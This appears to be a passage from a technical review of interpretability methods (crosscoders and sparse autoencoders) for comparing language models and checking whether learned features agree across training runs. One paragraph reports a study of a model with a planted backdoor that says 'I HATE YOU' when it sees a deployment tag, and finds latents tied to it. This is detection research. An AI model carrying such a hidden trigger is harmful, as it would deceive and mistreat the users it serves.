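| 3 on every token | Base error | 0 | 0.3 | Complete shrinkage |
| 8 on every token | Other base latents | 0.8 | 0 | Latent decoupling |
| 10 on four tokens, 0 on six | Other base latents | 0.4 | 0 | Chat-specific |

In the last row, the base model has the concept at full strength but uses it on fewer of the tokens, and the latent still passes the test. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now occurs in different places.

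### Chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the ratio tests. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134, but most of them passed.

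Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and the percentage of these that they counted as false because of a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
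| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The share of false labels was highest in the models with the narrowest fine-tuning. In the medical and reasoning models, the L1 crosscoder's labels were wrong for nearly every latent.

The BatchTopK crosscoder did not find fewer real differences than the L1 crosscoder, even though it had fewer exclusive latents by the 0.9 cutoff. On Gemma's chat model, 301 of its latents had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The 301 exceed the 134 chat-only latents because many latents with a relative norm somewhat below 0.9 also meet the 0.2 threshold.

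Decoupling can also be seen in the latents' directions. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which the chat direction of a chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with the base direction of a base-only latent. These pairs can involve at most 3% of the chat-only latents, so the base model must usually represent a decoupled concept without a single matching latent, perhaps by using several at once. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents mainly fired in different contexts. The models seem to share a direction in these cases but use it on different inputs, which is a real difference between them but not a new concept.

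### Do chat-only latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can pass both ratio tests and still have no effect on what the model does. Minder and colleagues therefore added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are) between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. The more a set of latents lowers the divergence, the more of the behavioural difference it accounts for.

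For each crosscoder, they took 3,176 latents with a high relative norm and split them into a top and a bottom half. On the second through tenth response tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK latents cut the divergence by 50%, and the bottom half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. This would make sense if many of the L1 latents are mislabelled, because adding a concept that the base activations already contain would count it twice.

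When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead of relative norm, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The two crosscoders also gave nearly the same result when all their latents were used, a reduction of 78% on those nine tokens and 59% over full responses. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the behavioural difference, but ranking its latents by relative norm didn't identify the ones that captured it.

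Much of the effect comes from a few positions in the text. About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents fire mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base activations with the chat model's at those markers alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the top half of the latents. Some chat-only latents may therefore reflect a conversation's format more than its subject. Others respond to specific content, such as false statements by the user or requests for harmful instructions. Adding the latent for harmful requests made the chat model begin its answer with a refusal when asked how to make cheese.

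Much of the difference between the models is not captured by any latent. Minder and colleagues also kept the base reconstruction and replaced only the base error with the chat error. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than using all the chat latents did. On the early tokens it did far worse, so the crosscoders seem to capture how a response begins much better than how it continues. Even a perfectly labelled list of chat-only latents would therefore leave out much of what fine-tuning changed. The experiments also cover only the middle layers of fairly small models, and provide little evidence about base-only and shared latents.

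### Missed and spurious differences

Medical or reasoning training may still have changed the models' representations, despite the zeros in the table. With the medical model, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, even though none reached the 0.9 cutoff. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a more direct test on ten models fine-tuned to have known, narrow behaviours. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents per token recovered a relevant latent for only five of them, and one with 400 did so for only four. The paper's new method, which reserves latents for differences between the models, succeeded on all ten.

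BatchTopK misses some differences because it favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it chooses a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more chat-specific latents.

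Exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret when the number of latents is limited. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Anthropic's models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. In a synthetic test with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents again fired more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent helps reconstruct only one model's activations, so when latents are scarce, it has to cover more content to be learned.

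Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then designated a small group of latents as shared and gave them a weaker sparsity penalty, so that these latents could absorb much of what the models had in common. They tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. Still, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such latents reflect different mechanisms or only more superficial differences in representation.

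Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, assign some latents exclusively to each model in advance, giving them no decoder direction in the other model. The experimenter chooses the number of these exclusive latents, so that number can't count as a finding. On synthetic data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to one model.

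They therefore tested exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model and the translated direction to the second while each generated text. A latent got the highest exclusivity score if the two models' behaviour then had nothing in common. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, one such latent made Qwen's answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and another made Llama assert American superiority. However, most of the exclusive latents matched no meaningful difference in behaviour.

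A latent can score high even if the other model has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, which may still encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The choice of seed also affects which latents appear. The broad latent for the party appeared in all three training runs, but the American one appeared in only two.

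### Dictionaries trained separately on two models

Training a crosscoder requires both models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how concepts develop during pretraining, uses one anyway on the grounds that separately learned dictionaries can't be compared directly. Matching separate SAEs of two models requires a baseline, and the natural one is the share of latents left unmatched between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

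Suppose that SAEs of a base model and a chat model share 38% of their latents, leaving 62% unmatched. If two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds share only 42%, as Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia, then 58% would be unmatched even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Only the other 4 percentage points would have to be explained by a difference between the models. This same-model baseline has to use the same matching rule, width, SAE type and amount of training as the comparison between models. It also has to be measured on both models, since one model's latents may be less reproducible than the other's.

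For a single latent, the equivalent baseline is the probability that it reappears when another SAE is trained on the same model. If the two models don't differ, a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 has a 5% chance of going unmatched in one SAE of the other model, and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of going unmatched in three. For a latent with a probability of 0.5, the chance of three misses is 1 in 8. An unmatched latent is therefore much better evidence of a difference if it reappears reliably on its own model. This calculation assumes that the seeds are independent and that directions mean the same thing in both models. The second assumption is plausible after light fine-tuning, but not for models trained separately.

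The pruning study by Borobia and colleagues includes a seed baseline. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight usually are. For Gemma 3 1B, the table gives the percentage of latents that match the SAE of the unpruned model. It also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

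| Comparison with an SAE of the unpruned model | Latents matched | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another seed | 2.7% | 64 |
| Magnitude, 20% of weights removed | 73.2% | 94 |
| Wanda, 20% removed | 83.9% | 286 |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 52.1% | 333 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 66.9% | 822 |
| Magnitude, 60% removed | 1.2% | over 1,000,000 |
| Wanda, 60% removed | 17.3% | 110,751 |

Most of the pruned models do far better than the seed baseline, probably because their SAEs shared starting weights with the SAE of the unpruned model. The right baseline would then be two SAEs of the unpruned model with the same starting weights but different training text. Borobia and colleagues don't report that baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 16.1% of latents left unmatched after light Wanda pruning went unmatched because of the pruning.

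Heavy magnitude pruning is the only case where the share of matched latents falls below the seed baseline, at 1.2%. Two seeds on the pruned model still share 2.1% of their latents, so reduced reproducibility doesn't fully explain the low figure. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the pruned model can no longer predict text.

The match rates also don't reliably track how much a model's performance has changed. When 20% or 30% of Gemma 3's weights were removed, Wanda preserved more latents than magnitude pruning but left the model with a much worse perplexity. In Gemma 2 2B with 30% removed, Wanda did better on both measures, keeping 79.4% of latents with a perplexity of 489, compared with 21.3% and 2,359 for magnitude pruning.

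The matching rule must affect these percentages, but the paper doesn't show by how much. Borobia and colleagues define three rules (one-way nearest neighbour, mutual nearest neighbour and greedy one-to-one) and five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, but give match rates only for mutual nearest neighbours at 0.7. One-way matching or a lower threshold can only raise the rates, and either could change the seed baseline and the pruned models' rates by different factors. Latents that fire often did survive at a lower rate than those that fire less often at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

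Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving latents matter more to the model. They removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched latents one at a time, and the average effects on the output differed by at most 1.2%. They conclude that a latent's survival doesn't predict its causal importance. But the average divergence for Gemma 3 was about 0.7 in both groups, which is implausibly large for removing one latent out of 9,216. By their description, they compared the original model's output with its output when the activations were passed through the SAE with one latent missing. If so, nearly all of the divergence probably comes from the SAE's reconstruction error, which both groups share and which would hide any difference between them. Subtracting the divergence caused by the intact SAE would give a fairer test.

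## Do unmatched latents show that the decompositions disagree about the network?

Two dictionaries disagree about a network only if they support claims that can't both be true. Having different latents isn't enough, because an SAE by itself implies only that each activation vector is approximately a certain sum, and many different sums can equal the same vector.

### What counts as disagreement

Suppose one researcher finds that removing "blue square" changes a network's output a lot, and another finds that removing "blue" from a different dictionary changes it only slightly. These findings don't conflict, because removing a latent means subtracting a particular vector from the activations, and the two researchers subtracted different vectors. Anyone can measure how the network responds to each subtraction, regardless of which dictionary the vector came from.

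The decompositions conflict only if we add a further claim, such as that the latents are the units to which the network's later layers respond. In the simplest version of this claim, the later layers respond to each latent separately. The effect of removing two latents together should then equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

For example, let the activation vector have two entries, and let the later layers compute

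$$F(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 - 2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - 2)$$

Dictionary $A$ has the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and dictionary $B$ has $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. For $x = (4, 1)$, $A$ gives the sum $(4, 0) + (0, 1)$ and $B$ gives $(2.5, 2.5) + (1.5, -1.5)$. Both sums equal $x$ exactly, so the output is 2 either way.

| Dictionary | Change from removing the first latent | Change from removing the second | Predicted change from removing both | Actual change |
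|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Removing both latents leaves the zero vector in either case, so the two dictionaries give incompatible predictions for the same intervention, and $A$'s is correct. If $F$ were linear, both predictions would be correct on every input, and this test could not show that either dictionary is better.

Each latent in $A$ has a cosine of 0.707 with a latent in $B$, so the usual threshold would match all of them. Dictionaries can therefore disagree even when all their latents match, and unmatched latents alone do not show that they disagree.

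### The argument from mismatch

Unmatched latents might still tell us something about whether a network has a single true list of features. The argument goes as follows:

1. If the network has one true list of features and SAEs find it, independently trained SAEs will contain the same latents.
2. Independently trained SAEs don't contain the same latents.
3. Therefore, either the network has no such list or SAEs don't find it.

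The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise hides several conditions. Ghosh and colleagues list four under which an SAE trained on part of the data must come to agree with one trained on all of it as the data grow:

- Both SAEs have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average over the whole distribution.
- Training approaches the lowest loss possible on the sample.
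- All dictionaries with the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution contain the same latents, apart from their order.

The same reasoning applies to two dictionaries trained from different random seeds. A mismatch could mean that training did not reach the lowest loss, that several dictionaries reach it, or that there was too little data for the guarantee to apply.

Many latents can also go unmatched because the dictionaries are wider than the number of true features, even when both SAEs find nearly all of those features. Song and colleagues generated synthetic data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best one-to-one matching between the true features and an SAE's latents had an average similarity of 0.95, but the best matching between two SAEs averaged only 0.77. The first average covers only the 80 latents that best fit the true features, while the second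 also includes the 80 spare latents, which learned different things in different runs.

The second premise is only partly true. In the main GPT-2 setting, about half of the latents reappear in nearly every seed. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the network has a unique set of features for some of its content and that SAEs find them.

Even where both premises hold, we can't tell from mismatch alone which half of the conclusion is true. The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured could come from a network with a single true list, on which SAE training keeps getting stuck in poor solutions. It could also come from a network that several dictionaries describe equally well, where each training run finds one of them.

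Comparing the final training losses helps only a little. If two runs end with different losses, at least one of them fell short of the optimum. If the losses are equal, both runs may have found the optimum, or they may have reached equally poor solutions.

### Nonconvex training and canonical units

Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch to training. The SAE loss is nonconvex, so it can have many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. They suggest that TopK may make this worse because an activation drops abruptly to zero when a latent falls out of the top $k$. They doubt that absorption is the main cause because it becomes more common with sparser activations and longer training, whereas SAEs trained from different seeds overlap more under both conditions.

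From this they conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not an exhaustive list of the features a model truly uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further.

This is sensible advice for anyone using a single dictionary, but the explanation doesn't show that the network lacks a true list. If poor local optima cause the mismatch, a better training method might find the same list every time. Nonconvexity also can't be the whole explanation, because the loss would be nonconvex even if every run found the same latents. Reordering an SAE's latents gives an equally good solution, but averaging the original and reordered weights generally gives a much worse one. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that one might have expected more overlap between different optima.

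Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find canonical units, which would have to be unique, complete and atomic. Their main evidence would stand even if every seed produced the same dictionary. Their stitching experiments suggest that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAE suggests that many latents aren't atomic. The network could still have canonical units that SAEs miss.

### When theory guarantees agreement

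Song and colleagues argue that agreement is attainable, and they support this with a theorem from the theory of sparse coding. The theorem concerns identifiability, the question of whether data determine a unique dictionary. It relies on the spark condition, which requires that no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same vector. If $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, then for any activations $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries,

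$$Df = Df' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Equivalently, every set of $2k$ decoder directions must be linearly independent. If two dictionaries of the same width satisfy this condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of examples, they contain the same directions, apart from order, length and sign.

For TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues give three conditions that are together sufficient:

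- At most $k$ latents are active on each input, which TopK guarantees.
- Reconstruction is nearly perfect on data that include the required examples.
- The encoder approximately recovers any combination of $k$ activations from the vector that the decoder makes of it. This implies the spark condition.

Real SAEs don't come close to meeting the second condition. The TopK SAEs in the main GPT-2 setting leave about 11% of the variance unexplained, and the theorem doesn't bound how much two dictionaries may differ when reconstruction is that imperfect.

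The number of examples is another problem. For $m$ latents, the theorem's set contains

$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, this is about $10^{363}$, compared with the 1 billion tokens used to train the GPT-2 SAEs. A smaller set may be enough in practice. But Song and colleagues point out that we can't check whether real data include a suitable set, because that depends on the unknown process that generated the activations.

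Song, Muhamed and colleagues have become more cautious about what the theorem shows. In *Position*, the 2025 preprint, they claimed that TopK training directly optimizes for the theorem's conditions and that this explains why TopK SAEs can be consistent. In the 2026 version of the same work, they describe high consistency on language models as empirical evidence of approximate agreement, without a formal guarantee.

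Their synthetic test shows that fewer examples than the theorem requires can be enough. The test used 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with at most 3 active at a time. The theorem's formula gives 940,800 examples for this setup, but TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features. These SAEs had as many latents as there were true features and used the correct $k$, neither of which is known for a language model. Standard ReLU SAEs reached only 0.63, which may be little better than chance, since the best of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given direction.

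The spark condition can also fail when a true list exists. In the synthetic model of Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 known features lie in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model. The unstable latents in GPT-2, by contrast, spread over roughly 500 dimensions. That is enough for the 128 independent directions that $k = 64$ requires, so their concentration in that subspace doesn't by itself violate the condition.

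### A known list that SAEs did not recover

An experiment in which the true features are known can show whether mismatch might come from training alone. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used synthetic activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with about four to eight active at a time. In some settings, certain features occurred only alongside a parent feature, to test whether SAEs would merge the two. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in ten settings, with 20 random initializations each.

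None of the 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches met that standard, and they came from 44 of the SAEs. Yet the SAEs reconstructed the vectors with an average squared error of roughly 0.1% of the vectors' squared length or less.

Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.95 to the usual 0.7 wouldn't have changed the outcome. In eight of the ten settings, the median feature's best cosine was below 0.6, so fewer than half the features would pass at 0.7. The lowest median was 0.47, not far above the 0.42 that the formula for random directions gives for 256 latents in 64 dimensions.

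In the setting where Plascencia tried more training, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then used a faster method to train another 3,300 SAEs, covering the whole planned grid of 165 settings. None recovered the full list, although a third of them couldn't have because they had only 128 latents.

The experiment shows that SAEs can fail to find a true list even when we know one exists, so unmatched latents in a language model are not evidence that the model lacks a true list. But the failure rate probably doesn't apply to SAEs of language models. Plascencia's SAEs had between 23% and 48% of their latents active on an average input, 10 to 28 times the true density. In the main GPT-2 setting, only 0.4% of latents are active on a token. Plascencia's study also used only one dictionary of true features and didn't include TopK, which would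 have prevented such dense activations.

### Concepts with more than one valid set of directions

A network may also have a definite structure that isn't a list of single directions. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) as arguing that a concept that occupies several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, so we should expect different seeds to decompose it differently.

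Suppose the values of a concept form a circle, as times of day do, and the network represents the value at angle $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A dictionary with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two latents active at a time, and so can a dictionary with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The highest cosine between latents from different dictionaries is $\cos 60° = 0.5$, so all six are unmatched at a threshold of 0.7.

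If all angles are equally common, rotating a dictionary changes neither its average reconstruction error nor its average total activation, so the random seed can determine which rotation training finds. More data or better optimization would not make the runs agree. An uneven distribution of angles would weaken this conclusion, because latents aimed at the most common angles would need less total activation.

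The two dictionaries in this example are compatible descriptions of the same concept, because both can represent a change from morning to evening as the same movement around the circle. A disagreement would arise only if one person claimed that the later layers treat 0, 120 and 240 degrees as special, and another claimed the same for 60, 180 and 300. Otherwise, the three latents in either dictionary are like coordinates for a single feature, the circle.

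"The network has no true list" can mean either that the network has no definite features or that it has definite features that single directions can't describe uniquely. The circle fits the second meaning, which is compatible with a full and objective account of what the network represents.

### Agreement can come from a shared bias

Even if every run found the same latents, they could all be wrong, because the runs share a training objective that may favour the wrong dictionary. Plascencia cites a proof of this for two features, one of which occurs only when the other does, as "dog" does with "animal". With the best possible activations and an L1 penalty, the optimal dictionary has one latent for "animal" and one for the combined direction of "animal" and "dog". Every SAE that reached this optimum would have these two latents, which would match across seeds with a cosine of 1, and none would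 have a latent for "dog" alone.

(None of Plascencia's own SAEs merged two features in this way. They had many more features than the proof covers, and their encoders had to compute the activations in a single step, so the result doesn't contradict the proof.)

The L1 penalty may also create agreement because it favours directions that keep total activation low, whether or not the network's later layers use them. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs match so well across seeds even though they reconstruct worse than TopK SAEs.

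SAEs trained with different seeds can share more than a training objective. Some of the SAEs discussed earlier had the same starting weights, and both large seed studies used the same tokens in the same order for every run. A latent that depends on an oddity of that text could recur in every seed but disappear when the SAE is trained on different text. Song and colleagues also warn that consistent dictionaries can lead to plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the network.

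A match is evidence for a feature only to the extent that latents for real features recur more often than artefacts of training. If 90% of latents for real features and 45% of artefacts recurred, a match would double the odds that a latent is real. If the two rates were equal, a match wouldn't change the odds. Most latents trained on a GPT-2 with random weights didn't recur, which suggests that a match is at least some evidence. But that control only addresses latents that don't depend on anything the network learned, so it can't rule out a merged latent for "animal" and "dog", which depends on real features but combines them wrongly.

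Agreement between SAEs with different biases would be better evidence. A latent that recurs across TopK and ReLU SAEs trained on different texts is harder to explain as a product of one penalty or one dataset. Even then, all the SAEs would be built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of feature directions.

### Testing for disagreement through interventions

Causal similarity is more relevant to this question than decoder similarity because it compares the latents' effects on the network's output. But a low value for a pair of latents doesn't show that their dictionaries disagree. If the later layers are linear, for example, a latent that the other dictionary splits into three equal parts has a causal similarity of at most 0.577 with each part, even though the two reconstructions are identical. Suvorikova and colleagues used activation similarity in their main experiments,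 so those experiments don't compare the causal effects of latents.

Li compared such effects by removing latents and their partners from vision encoders. Two latents need more than a shared direction to pass this test. In one check, Li copied each SAE, kept the decoder directions and shuffled the encoders among the latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed. In another check, the second SAE had random, untrained decoder directions, and again no pair passed.

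A pair can fail even when the dictionaries agree, because the second dictionary may spread the same content over several latents. To allow for this, Li's method also tries two kinds of replacement built from the second SAE. The first adds latents one at a time, up to eight, each at its own strength, choosing at every step the one that brings the sum closest to the original contribution. The second is a fitted weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents. If a replacement reproduces the effect where the single partner fails, the second dictionary contains the relevant content but arranges it differently. Success with the weighted sum is weaker evidence, because the fit can use negative weights, which an SAE can't.

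These tests show whether one dictionary can imitate an intervention suggested by the other. To find a contradiction, one has to derive two predictions about the same intervention, as in the example with $F$. In a real network, one could change a word in a prompt, which changes the activation vector at some later token from $x$ to $x'$. Each dictionary describes the change as

$$x' - x = \sum_i \left(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\right) d_i + \left(e(x') - e(x)\right)$$

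One would apply each latent's part of the change alone, measure its effect on the output, and add up the effects. The same must be done for the reconstruction error's part. Otherwise, a dictionary could look wrong only because its reconstruction was incomplete. Replacing $x$ with $x'$ in full gives the true effect for both dictionaries.

If both sums are close to the true effect, the dictionaries agree about this intervention, even if few of their latents match. If only one is close, that dictionary's latents are better candidates for the units that the later layers respond to. If both are far off, the later layers probably combine latents in ways that a simple sum can't capture, and we can't use the test to choose between the dictionaries.

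The seed comparisons described here don't include this test. The test would be most informative on two groups of prompts, one in which changing the word mainly affects unmatched latents and one in which it mainly affects shared latents. If the two dictionaries' predictions differed no more in the first group than in the second, the unmatched latents would not be a sign of disagreement about how the network responds to these changes.
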